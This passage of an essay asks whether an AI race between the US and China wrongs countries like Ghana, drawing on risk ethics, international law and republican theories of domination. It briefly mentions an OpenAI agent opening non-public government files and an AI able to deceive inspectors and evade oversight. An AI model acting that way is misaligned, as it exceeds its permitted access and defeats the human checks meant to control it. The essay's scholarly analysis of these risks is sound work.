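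Some insiders give much higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about 50 percent, without a time limit. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. People who worry about extinction are more likely to work on preventing it and to speak publicly about it. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the makers of an interview series that included Irving admit their sample is unrepresentative. By contrast, forecasters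 in an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. The difference suggests how much danger speed might add, though it doesn't estimate the effect of a race, because AI could progress rapidly without one. If a catastrophe killed 10 percent of Ghanaians, an extra 8 percentage points of risk would mean about 280,000 expected deaths in Ghana.

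Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. Over three rounds, the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. They put the chance that competition between AI developers or states will cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 16.6 percent if governments and companies add no new precautions. "Catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or only a financial loss of $100 billion, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. With practical precautions, the experts put the chance between 5 and 10 percent. If they are right, the racing states are choosing not to remove a good part of the danger.

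### Consent and compensation

The simplest moral rule, that nobody may put others at risk without their consent, forbids too much. It would rule out driving to work, which slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way, and flying, because an airline cannot ask permission from each village under its route. If every person on Earth had a veto, even slow and careful AI development would be impossible, because no precaution reduces the risk to zero.

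In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks how small a chance of harm violates someone's rights, and finds no obvious place to draw the line. He considers permitting risky actions as long as whoever takes the risk compensates anyone it harms, but sees two problems. People fear some harms even when they know they would be compensated, and that fear also affects people who are never harmed. Compensation also restores victims only to where they were before, whereas people who could refuse in advance could demand a share of the profit.

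Both problems apply to Ghana. Its government might have agreed to some AI development in return for cheap access to the models, but a state that races without asking takes away its chance to bargain. Compensation could cover a hacked bank or a failed power grid, but not extinction, which would leave no one to pay or receive it. A racing state could pay Ghana in advance for bearing the risk, but the price would be fair only if Ghana were free to refuse.

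### Hansson's fair system of risks

In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risks by others. He thinks this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person. For example, cars endanger a pedestrian who never drives, but she also benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and the same rules limit every driver.

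An AI race doesn't seem like a fair system for Ghana. Ghanaians expose Americans and Chinese to no comparable danger, so there is no exchange of risks, and they have no part in making the rules. They might still gain a lot from AI, so whether the system works to their advantage depends on the alternative. Even a race might be better for Ghana than a world without advanced AI, but it is probably worse than slower development with better testing.

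When slower development is possible, a race should be compared with it. If such alternatives were ignored, a factory could poison a river whenever its jobs were worth more to the people downstream than clean water, even if a cheap filter would have given them both. Under Hansson's test, a state may therefore expose Ghana to some danger by developing AI, but it may not add to that danger merely to finish before a rival.

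### What each person could reject

Contractualists hold that an action is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by someone. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so many small benefits cannot outweigh one person's very serious loss. This makes it difficult for them to deal with risk. For example, a vaccine might save many children and kill a few, and the few who die seem to have the strongest complaint.

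In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues for judging a policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be unlucky. If a vaccine lowers every child's chance of dying, no child has reason to reject it, even though some will die from it.

Suppose racing brings new medicines two years earlier and adds 1 percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. A patient in Boston with terminal cancer may well accept this trade. But a healthy ten-year-old in Ghana has well under a 1 percent chance of dying in the next two years, so earlier medicine cannot make up for the added danger. On Frick's view she could reject the race, however many cancer patients would benefit. His argument could still justify a race that made AI very slightly more dangerous and brought large benefits to everyone.

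John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk is objectionable even if it never leads to harm, because it takes away safe options. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker who misses them all has still lost the safe paths she thought she had. Losing safe options reduces people's control over their own lives, so whoever imposes a risk has to be able to justify it to them.

People in Ghana can learn about the AI race and still have no way to avoid its risks, because they can't move away from a danger that covers the whole planet as they could from a dangerous factory. If racing adds substantially to the danger of a global catastrophe, it takes away a lot of their options. One might object that the walker loses very little if she never learns of the traps, which is a fair point about small risks.

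### The no-harm rule in international law

Under international law, a state also may not let activities on its territory seriously damage other countries. The rule comes from a case in which fumes from a metal smelter in Trail, a Canadian town near the American border, damaged crops and timber in Washington State. The two countries went to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence shows the injury. Canada had to pay for the damage and limit the smelter's emissions.

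More generally, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas outside any state's control. The court could not decide, however, whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence, when its survival is at stake. A peacetime technology programme is very far from that situation, though a racing government might try to rely on the question the court left open.

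In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had approved two paper mills on a river they share. The court said the duty requires a state to use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state that took proper care does not breach it if an accident still happens. The court also held that a state must assess a project's environmental effects beforehand if the project might seriously harm a neighbour.

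In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the court applied a strict version of this duty to greenhouse gases. States must regulate private companies as well as control their own activities, and a state remains responsible for its own contribution even if many others add to the same harm. This is a useful precedent for AI because private companies do most of the frontier work and two states are racing.

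But all these decisions concern the environment. They would apply fairly naturally to nuclear fallout or a laboratory accident, less clearly to a cyberattack, and hardly at all to economic dependence. An older ICJ case, *Corfu Channel* (1949), may cover cyberattacks better. The court held Albania responsible after British warships hit mines in its waters, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. The law is more favourable to Ghana on the size of the risk. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders, a low probability of disaster counts as a significant risk.

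### What due diligence would require

If this duty applies to AI, the United States and China would each have to do at least the following:

- Before a company trains or releases a much more capable model, assess what that model could do to people abroad.
- Make safety tests compulsory, and stop companies from continuing when a system fails them.
- Warn countries that an accident could affect, consult them beforehand, and tell them promptly when something goes wrong.
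- Prepare to shut down a dangerous system, and help other countries to prepare too.

A state could do all this and remain a leader in AI, but it would have to give up some speed. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September would help them warn each other, but it would not help them warn countries outside the race, such as Ghana.

Enforcement is weak. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, China has given none, and both can veto action by the UN Security Council. Even winning a case may achieve little. In *Pulp Mills*, the court found that Uruguay had failed to notify and negotiate with Argentina properly, but it did not find that Uruguay had caused illegal pollution, and the mill already operating stayed open.

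Ghana could still ask other countries to support a request for an advisory opinion on AI. The UN General Assembly can request one without the racing states' consent, as it did on climate change after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The opinion wouldn't be binding, but governments and national courts could cite it as a standard.

### Igniting the atmosphere

Manhattan Project scientists considered a risk to the whole world before they tested the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe calculated that it couldn't, and by the test in July 1945 the project's leading physicists were confident he was right.

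According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton later said that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the estimate came out slightly lower. Bethe disputed that there had ever been any such chance. In a 1946 technical report, written after the bomb had been used, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin found that the air would always lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it, but they still called further work "highly desirable".

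A three-in-a-million chance of killing the 2.3 billion people then alive meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The median answer in AI Impacts' survey is more than 30,000 times as high as Compton's limit. The comparison is rough, since the survey covers all future AI and includes outcomes that people would survive. Still, many AI researchers think the danger is far greater than Compton was reportedly willing to accept.

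The physicists could also check their fear with equations and measurements. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, although in 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to estimate it and call it the "Compton constant". The Manhattan Project is a mixed model of how to impose risk, because its scientists investigated the danger seriously but in secret, and neutral countries had no opportunity to object.

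### The Marshall Islands

From 1946 to 1958 the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. In February 1946, the American military governor asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave temporarily, for the good of mankind. They agreed, but the US government had already chosen their home as the test site, so it is hard to call this free consent. From 1947 the United States governed the islands as a UN trustee and had a duty to protect the inhabitants' health and land.

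The worst accident was the Castle Bravo test in March 1954. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands, and the navy took more than two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap, many of whom suffered burns and hair loss. Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to stop the tests, but the United States continued them for four more years. Under an agreement that took effect in 1986, the United States provided a $150 million fund to settle all claims. A tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid.

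The American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands show that a powerful state can go through the formalities of consent and compensation without obtaining much real consent or paying much compensation. They also give reason to be wary of expert confidence, because American weapons scientists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere but underestimated the yield of the Bravo test. The comparison with AI is limited, since the United States controlled the islands and deliberately exploded bombs there, whereas a state racing to build AI does not choose a country such as Ghana as a test site. However, Ghanaians would have even less chance to evacuate than the islanders did.

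The closest AI incident so far is tiny by comparison. In 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. This shows that AI from one country can intrude on another country's government, and that the duty to warn others is already relevant. It proves very little else, because human hackers also break into government websites, and opening files is much less serious than disabling a power grid. It also doesn't show that a race was to blame, since a developer under no pressure could have made the same mistake.

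### What the racing states can say in reply

A racing state can answer that Ghana will share the benefits. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about "missed uses" and being left behind. Ghanaians may want AI tutors and doctors as soon as possible, and it would be arrogant to assume they would vote for a slowdown.

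However, the same essay notes that 750 million people lack stable electricity and more than two billion are not connected to the internet. For many of them, faster progress at the frontier will matter less than power lines and cheap phones. Only benefits that result from racing can justify a race. If safer development would bring Ghana the same medicine a little later, the race's only benefit is the earlier arrival. And unless Ghana has an enforceable right to its share of the benefits, it is accepting a definite risk in return for a promise.

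The other reply is that Ghana would face a rival's risks anyway, but a second project would add to them. Suppose that an American project and a Chinese project each have an independent 5 percent chance of causing a global disaster. The risk to Ghana is 5 percent if only one goes ahead and almost double that, 9.75 percent, if both do. Each government is still responsible for the danger it adds, as the ICJ said about emissions.

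The reply is stronger if one project replaces the other. If a careful American project would persuade China to abandon a reckless one, it could make Ghana safer. But the racing state would need evidence of this and should present it to the countries it claims to protect. They may judge the two racers differently than Washington or Beijing does.

### How other countries could have a say

A right to be consulted is much weaker than the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it, and easier to put into practice. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies where consultation could begin: a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's opportunities and risks, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all governments can discuss them. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay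 against.

The panel could give Ghana expert advice that doesn't come from the racing states or their companies. But neither the panel nor the Dialogue can stop a training run, and neither covers military AI, where a race for supremacy would be most dangerous. Most countries have few other options. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, a UN advisory body reviewed prominent international efforts to govern AI and found that the wealthy G7 countries had joined all of them and more than a hundred countries had joined none.

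A body with inspectors, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have more power. In early 2026, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, estimated a 6.6 percent chance that the United States and China would join or agree to such a body by 2029. The Trump administration says it rejects global governance of AI.

Middle powers (influential countries that are not superpowers, such as Canada, Japan and the Netherlands) may be able to achieve more by acting together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in January 2026 that his country was working on AI with other democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes a coalition that would try to stop anyone from building superintelligence and would use trade restrictions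 to press the superpowers to join.

Such a coalition would have leverage, because the United States and China both rely on foreign suppliers and markets. Its members could start with a more modest step, such as selling chip-making equipment only to countries that accept safety inspections. But they would suffer badly if a superpower retaliated, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal. Ghana sells nothing that the racing states need for their AI, so it would depend on the middle powers to represent it. The middle powers could reduce that dependence by giving countries like Ghana a vote in the coalition from the start.

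## Whether a benevolent AI power would still wrong the nations under it

A race for supremacy might end without disaster, and the state that gains a decisive advantage might use its AI to cure diseases, prevent wars and send every country a share of the profits. People in Ghana, for example, would then have no complaint about the outcome, but they would live under a foreign government that could do whatever it liked to them. Whether that wrongs them depends largely on what freedom is.

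### The kind master

A slave whose master never gives him an order can choose his own work, marry whom he likes and go where he pleases. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, he is free. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, think he is still unfree because he does all this by permission, which his master could withdraw at any time.

As Philip Pettit explains in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), this idea goes back to the Romans, who contrasted the slave's dependence on a master's will with a free citizen's independence. Pettit, its best-known living defender, identifies freedom with non-domination. One agent dominates another in some choice if it can interfere in that choice more or less at will, even if it never does. For example, an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets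 her speak her mind at every election.

Wood (2015) says in *Republican International Relations* that a power to interfere with people doesn't dominate them if something forces its holder to respect their interests, as they themselves see them. A court can jail people without dominating them, provided they can appeal and judges who abuse their power face a penalty. A slave has no such protection. He may get better treatment by flattering his master, but a free person would not need to. Pettit's test of freedom is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear the other's power or defer to it.

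### From slaves to states

In his 2010 article *A Republican Law of Peoples*, Pettit extended this account to international relations, arguing that other states, corporations and international bodies can all dominate a state. This domination matters because the state's people gain much less from controlling their government if an outsider controls it too. Laborde and Ronzoni, in *What is a Free State?*, also connect the domination of a state to the domination of its citizens.

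A supreme AI power could constrain other nations without openly threatening them. *How Should Republicans Conceive of Solidarity Beyond Borders?* (Ronzoni 2024) points out that a corporation able to move its factories abroad often doesn't have to mention it, because governments guess what it wants and keep labour standards low. Members of Ghana's parliament might likewise consider how Washington or Beijing would react before taxing foreign AI companies. Ghanaians would still have free elections, but their votes would decide only the questions that the supreme state was willing to leave to them.

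Wood thinks nations could escape domination only by having roughly equal power or by living under a common sovereign that protects them all. He rejects equal power. Modern armies need aircraft and tanks, which can be used to attack, as well as purely defensive fortifications, and research on cyberdefence is just as useful for cyberattacks. Even with equal militaries, rich countries could bully poor ones with embargoes. Making countries equal in every respect would mean breaking up the large ones, and forcing this on people who are attached to their country would be another form of domination.

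Wood also finds a voluntary league of the kind Kant proposed inadequate, even if every member keeps its promises. Any member could leave and none could compel another, so each would depend on the others' domestic politics, much as the slave depends on his master's good nature. Wood concludes that the world needs a minimal global state that would control military power, enforce its members' equal rights, prevent extreme poverty and otherwise leave them alone. Members could contest its decisions.

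Other republicans ask for less. Ronzoni thinks republics work best when they are small enough for citizens to keep watch on their rulers, so she wants international institutions that protect many free states without merging them. In 2010 Pettit put his hopes in coalitions of weaker states and in international forums where strong states have to give reasons that others can accept. He also doesn't require the guarantee that Wood wants, because he thinks it can be enough for social norms and the prospect of disgrace to reliably restrain the powerful.

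National AI supremacy fails all these standards. It would end any rough equality of power, and no coalition of weaker states could resist the supreme state. That state might call itself the world's common sovereign, but unlike Wood's sovereign, which answers to its members, it would answer to nobody abroad.

### What weaker states would lose

Weaker states today can protect themselves from a great power by allying against it, bargaining with it, resisting it or hiding things from it.

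A decisive advantage would make defensive alliances useless. Other countries could still agree to stop trading with the supreme state, but a boycott would work only while that state needed their goods.

Weaker countries would find it much harder to bargain. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, Egypt turned to the Soviet Union, which later financed the dam. Under a supreme state, countries would have no rival to turn to. Some would still have something to sell, such as Dutch chip-making machines or Chinese rare earths. But that leverage would shrink as the supreme state used AI to find substitutes, and it could also take what it wanted by force.

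Armed resistance has often worked because occupiers lose lives and money. North Vietnam and the Taliban both outlasted American forces that they could not defeat in open battle, partly because American voters grew tired of these losses. An occupier with automated forces would lose few lives and might have plenty of money. Strikes and boycotts, which Gandhi's followers used against British rule, depend on the ruler needing people's labour and purchases, and a highly automated economy might need very little of either.

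Hiding might remain possible longest, depending on how well AI can search. A country might conceal a few dissidents or a small research group for years. But if it could conceal something that threatened the supreme state, that state would not have a decisive advantage.

### How far a state resembles a superintelligence

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we're lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Many researchers try to make sure that a superintelligence would care about human welfare, but Sparrow argues that it would dominate us even if they succeeded.

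Sparrow considers two ways around this. First, a friendly superintelligence might ask us what we want and do it. But citizens can restrain a government because they can ultimately overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Second, its designers might guarantee that it would never want to harm us. Sparrow answers that we would remain at its mercy if it could still harm us should it ever want to. It would have to be incapable of wanting to harm us, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

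A kind state with AI supremacy would also be too powerful to overthrow, so much of this applies to it. But a state differs from a superintelligence in some important ways. It consists of people who disagree, and foreigners can sometimes win some of them over. In 2008, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts. A superintelligence might contain no judges, journalists or opposition parties to appeal to. Foreigners would therefore have some protection under a supreme state, but only while its government obeyed its courts.

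Foreigners can also understand what a human government is doing. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of legitimate government rely on an unstated assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. For example, people have to be able to tell when a decision is arbitrary in order to contest it. This assumption holds between states, since Ghanaian diplomats can judge American policy about as well as American diplomats can. It would fail if the supreme state made its decisions through a superintelligence, whose advice its own officials might not understand.

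In one respect, a kind state would be worse than a kind machine, because a superintelligence's goals might not change with each new government.

Sparrow accepts that becoming AI's pets might be the right choice in some circumstances, but says we should see it as a threat rather than a promise. The same is true of a benevolent AI power. Its benefits could be worth some loss of freedom, but people who accepted them would still have lost that freedom.

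### The argument from self-determination

A separate objection appeals to self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political order and development. The UN Charter of 1945 lists respect for self-determination among the UN's purposes, but it also allowed colonial powers to promote self-government according to their colonies' "varying stages of advancement". A government that wanted to keep a colony could therefore say that the colony's people were not ready for independence.

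In December 1960 the UN General Assembly rejected this excuse in Resolution 1514, which declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It passed by 89 votes to none, with the United States, Britain and France among the nine abstentions. General Assembly resolutions do not usually bind states, but the International Court of Justice held in its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands that this one reflected a right to self-determination in customary law.

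A benevolent AI power would probably use the same excuse. It could say that its AI would run Ghana's hospitals and budget better than Ghana's ministers, and it might well be right. Colonial governments said similar things about their own officials, often with much less justification. The resolution's answer applies to both because it doesn't depend on who would govern better. A people may ask for foreign help, but needing help doesn't give foreigners the right to rule them.

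In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew argues that anticolonial leaders wanted to change the international order as well as win independence. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, and Michael Manley, prime minister of Jamaica, believed that new states would otherwise remain dependent. Leaders of this movement therefore helped establish self-determination as a right at the UN, tried to build regional federations, and in the 1970s campaigned for a New International Economic Order.

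Getachew also shows that international membership can be unequal. Ethiopia joined the League of Nations in 1923 after accepting special obligations on slavery, and Italy later cited slavery there to justify its 1935 invasion. Amodei's proposed coalition, which would admit countries as they met its standards, could create a similar second-class membership. However, the anticolonial leaders' history is a better guide to what free states need than to how they might get it, because the leaders' own plans mostly failed. The West Indies Federation lasted only four years, and rich countries never accepted most of the new economic order.

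Self-determination and non-domination do not always go together. If Ghanaians had votes in the US Congress, they would have some check on American power, but Americans could still outvote them on how to run Ghana. A supreme state that never interfered in Ghana would still dominate it, but would arguably leave its self-determination intact.

In practice, even the kindest AI power would have to interfere with other countries' development. To keep a decisive advantage, it would have to stop anyone else from building equally powerful AI, which means controlling part of every other country's research and industry for as long as its supremacy lasts. Countries without nuclear weapons accept similar restrictions under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they chose to join it and can withdraw with three months' notice.

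### Whether the argument proves too much

The United States and China could already overpower Ghana. If having that power counts as domination, the argument seems to imply that every large country wrongs weaker ones, and it is unclear what is special about AI.

Many republicans accept that great powers already dominate others. Ronzoni's examples include the International Monetary Fund, which can make its support conditional on harsh reforms. But domination comes in degrees, depending on how many of a country's choices a stronger state can interfere with and how much it would lose by doing so. If the United States invaded Ghana today, it would lose lives, trade and friendships, and China might help Ghana. These deterrents protect Ghana imperfectly, but AI supremacy would remove most of them and so make an existing wrong much worse.

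A better objection is that a world of competing states contains more domination than a world with one benevolent master. Wood himself says that domination is most widespread where there is no common authority. A benevolent supreme state could have stopped Iraq from invading Kuwait in 1990 and Russia from invading Ukraine in 2022. It could protect countries with violent neighbours better than anything has before.

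Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small country has a 20 percent chance of being attacked in the next fifty years, but only a 2 percent chance of mistreatment under a kind supreme state. If it cares only about how likely interference is, it should welcome the supreme state. Pettit says that people under another's power have a further complaint, however unlikely that power is to be used. He may be right, but republicans like him still have to say how much extra danger a country should accept to avoid having a master. A country that fears invasion could reasonably decide that 18 percentage points of added risk is too much.

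Still, that country cannot make the decision for everyone. Estonia relies on American protection because it chose to join NATO, and it is free to leave. Brazilians would come under a supreme state's power whether or not they wanted its protection. Supremacy would also replace several dangers that partly limit one another with a single unchecked danger.

### Kolodny's objection and Pettit's reply

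The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues in his 2023 book *The Pecking Order* that republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with slavery. He thinks the main complaint is about inferiority, or ranking beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He also thinks non-domination is impossible. If someone dominates you merely because they could interfere with you, then so does any group of neighbours who could gang up on you, even if they have never thought of doing so. Everyone would then always be dominated, so AI supremacy could hardly introduce domination.

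In his 2026 reply, a draft for a seminar at New York University, Pettit distinguishes between an existing agent that can interfere with you and the possibility that such an agent will come to exist. Strangers in a café do not dominate a customer just because they could unite against him, but they do if they are hostile racists who each know that they would back one another up. Pettit adds that an agent can dominate only if it knows about its power.

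This is a good reply to the charge that domination is everywhere. It also implies that no future AI power dominates Ghana today. Domination would begin once a state had a decisive advantage and knew it.

Pettit and Kolodny would disagree most about a supreme state that never used its power. According to Pettit, who is a party to this dispute, Kolodny thinks power makes someone inferior only if the stronger party uses or welcomes it, or the weaker party submits to it. Pettit's example is Torvald, the husband in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, who has legal power over his wife Nora. If Torvald regretted this power and treated Nora entirely with goodwill, Kolodny would have no complaint on this reading, but Pettit would say that Torvald still dominated her.

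Kolodny also thinks that only individuals can rank above or below each other, so Ghana could not be inferior to the United States. But Ghanaians could still complain about ranking beneath the American officials who decided what happened to them. Kolodny lists conditions that can make officials' power acceptable, such as equal influence for the people they govern and accountability to them. He doesn't require all of them, but a supreme state would give foreigners neither influence nor accountability. And since it would have to use its power to suppress rival AI, it could not claim to be like the regretful Torvald. On Kolodny's account, then, foreigners would have a complaint against almost any realistic AI power, even if Pettit is wrong about domination.

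### Governments that dominate their own people

Some of the governments under a supreme state would be tyrannies. Pettit holds that only states that represent their people have a valid claim against domination by outsiders, so North Korea's rulers would have no such claim if they lost their independence. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges this restriction.

Ordinary North Koreans have their own complaint, whatever their rulers may claim, because their government already dominates them and a foreign state with power over that government would be a second master. If the foreign state overthrew the regime, helped them build a free government and then gave up its power over them, they would be much freer. If it kept that power, they would still have a master, though probably a far kinder one. A prisoner in a labour camp might gladly accept that, but his suffering would not justify the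 same power over Ghana or Japan.

Self-determination can also protect oppressive governments. Resolution 1514 condemns attempts to break up a country's territory and contains little about peoples who want to leave a newly independent state. When Biafra tried to secede from Nigeria in 1967, most African governments sided with Nigeria. A government that appeals to self-determination against a supreme state should therefore have to show that it speaks for its people.

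### What could cure the wrong

A state might gain supremacy through an unplanned breakthrough. Pettit notes that people can have a complaint about domination even when nobody is to blame for it, in which case they should address it to whoever can put things right. Other countries could therefore rightly demand that the state give up the resulting power, even though it did nothing wrong by making the discovery.

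Generosity would not be enough, since a donor can always stop paying. Wood thinks a larger body should guarantee aid and give the recipients a say in it, and a share of AI profits should be handled the same way.

A veto over how the supreme state used its AI would help only if that state could not ignore it. The United States and its partners invaded Iraq in 2003 without clear authorisation from the UN Security Council, and the council could not stop them. A legal veto would constrain a state with a decisive advantage even less.

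Sharing control of the AI systems could make a veto enforceable. Between 1959 and 1963, Britain hosted American-made Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only if a British officer and an American officer each turned a key. The most powerful AI systems could similarly be designed to run only with approval from several governments, with the necessary computers spread across their territories. This would fail if one government could copy the models and run them without the others. The governments sharing control could also join together to dominate other countries, so countries such as Ghana would need a share of control too.

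Another option is to limit the supreme state's computing power and let inspectors check that it complies. This protects other countries only if they could respond before the state broke out of the limits. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to respond. Similarly, a limit on computing power would protect other countries if the state needed 18 months to rebuild its AI advantage and they could stop it within 12, but they would still depend on its goodwill if it could simply switch its data centres back on.

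A right to leave is valuable only if countries can safely use it. In 1966 France left NATO's military command and told American forces to leave its territory, and they did. Ten years earlier, Hungary had announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet forces overthrew its government within days. If an AI power could reach every country, leaving an alliance would not put a country beyond that power's control. The supreme state should not have the same right to leave as its weaker partners, because Wood's objection to leagues applies most to the strongest member, which could leave and take its AI with it.

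All these cures work only if people can understand what the AI is doing. Rost argues that checks which work independently in today's institutions would tend to fail together under a superintelligence, because they all rely on the same capacity for oversight. An AI that could deceive the inspectors could probably deceive the governments holding the keys too. Other countries might therefore need their own AI, good enough to check the leader's systems, and the leader would have to let them have it.

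A state that can revoke its limits whenever it likes has not given up dominance. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the six months' notice the treaty required. A similar treaty on AI would leave other countries dependent on American politics if six months was too short for them to respond. Any limit can be broken, but a state no longer dominates others in this way if breaking its limits would be so slow and difficult that they could prevent it. It might still be the most powerful country in the world without being supreme. A government that means to accept such limits should do so before it gains supremacy, because afterwards nobody could hold it to its promise.

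## Whether one nation may set the values of transformative AI

A state that gave up supremacy could still have a lasting effect on everyone else through the AI it had built. Its engineers would have decided what the system aims at, what it refuses to do and whose instructions it follows. If the system can reshape economies and governments, those choices affect people everywhere. In the extreme case, called value lock-in, one set of values prevails for a very long time and nobody can revise it.

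Some of a government's values are probably wrong, even if they are better than its rivals'. This weakens any claim that having better values entitles it to choose the values of transformative AI alone.

### Mistakes that nobody could correct

Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. Mill defended both individual liberty and British rule in India. In 1927 the US Supreme Court voted eight to one to let Virginia sterilise a young woman whom the state called feeble-minded. All of them were confident, and some had thought about ethics more carefully than most people do today. Our generation is probably making moral errors of this size too. Our descendants may condemn how we treat farm animals or prisoners, or something that hardly anyone questions yet.

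This history is also a record of progress, so our values are more likely to be right than Aristotle's. But that progress happened because later people could overrule earlier ones. Abolitionists could publish, voters could replace governments and colonies could rebel. A state that fixed its values in a system nobody could overrule would end that process.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this could become possible within our lifetimes. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists several of the mechanisms he has in mind, including AGI-enforced institutions and a global concentration of power. A constitution today depends on judges and officials, who retire and change their minds. AGI could apply the same text in the same way for centuries, as long as someone kept copies of the system and protected its computers. Forethought's *How to Make the Future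 Better* describes how a country with a temporary lead could outgrow every other country without fighting, by claiming unowned resources in the solar system, with perhaps a billion times the energy that sunlight brings to Earth.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. He therefore expects events in the next few decades to settle a good part of how well or badly things go. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is one philosopher's judgment, and he says he isn't very confident that the events he describes will happen.

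In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters and then hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best before doing anything irrevocable. The economist Robin Hanson objects that only a very strong world government could stop everyone from taking irrevocable steps, and that such a government might never give up its power. This is a serious problem for a formal worldwide pause, but less so for the more modest idea that no state should close off questions that the rest of humanity is still arguing about. MacAskill himself told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he has "no clue" what a good society shared with advanced AI looks like.

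### How to choose when unsure which values are right

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) uses a dinner order to explain the main methods for handling moral uncertainty. Kira would enjoy a pork pie most, linguine with clams less and lentil curry least. She is 40 percent confident that only human welfare matters, 30 percent that the welfare of animals such as pigs matters but that of clams is negligible, 10 percent that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20 percent that eating pork is always wrong.

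If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she orders the pie, although she is 60 percent sure this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, which has a 50 percent chance of being permissible. Neither rule accounts for how much is at stake. Ordering the pie gives her slightly more pleasure if one theory is right, but involves her in killing a creature that matters if another is.

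MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule that does count the stakes, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. Each theory scores every option for how choiceworthy it is. Kira multiplies each score by her confidence in that theory, adds up the results for each dish, and orders the one with the highest total:

Expected choiceworthiness of an option = Σ (confidence in a theory × that theory's score for the option)

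She would probably order the curry, because she gives up little if only humans matter and avoids a serious wrong if one of the other views is right. A government that simply gives AI the values it finds most plausible follows the same rule that led Kira to choose the pie.

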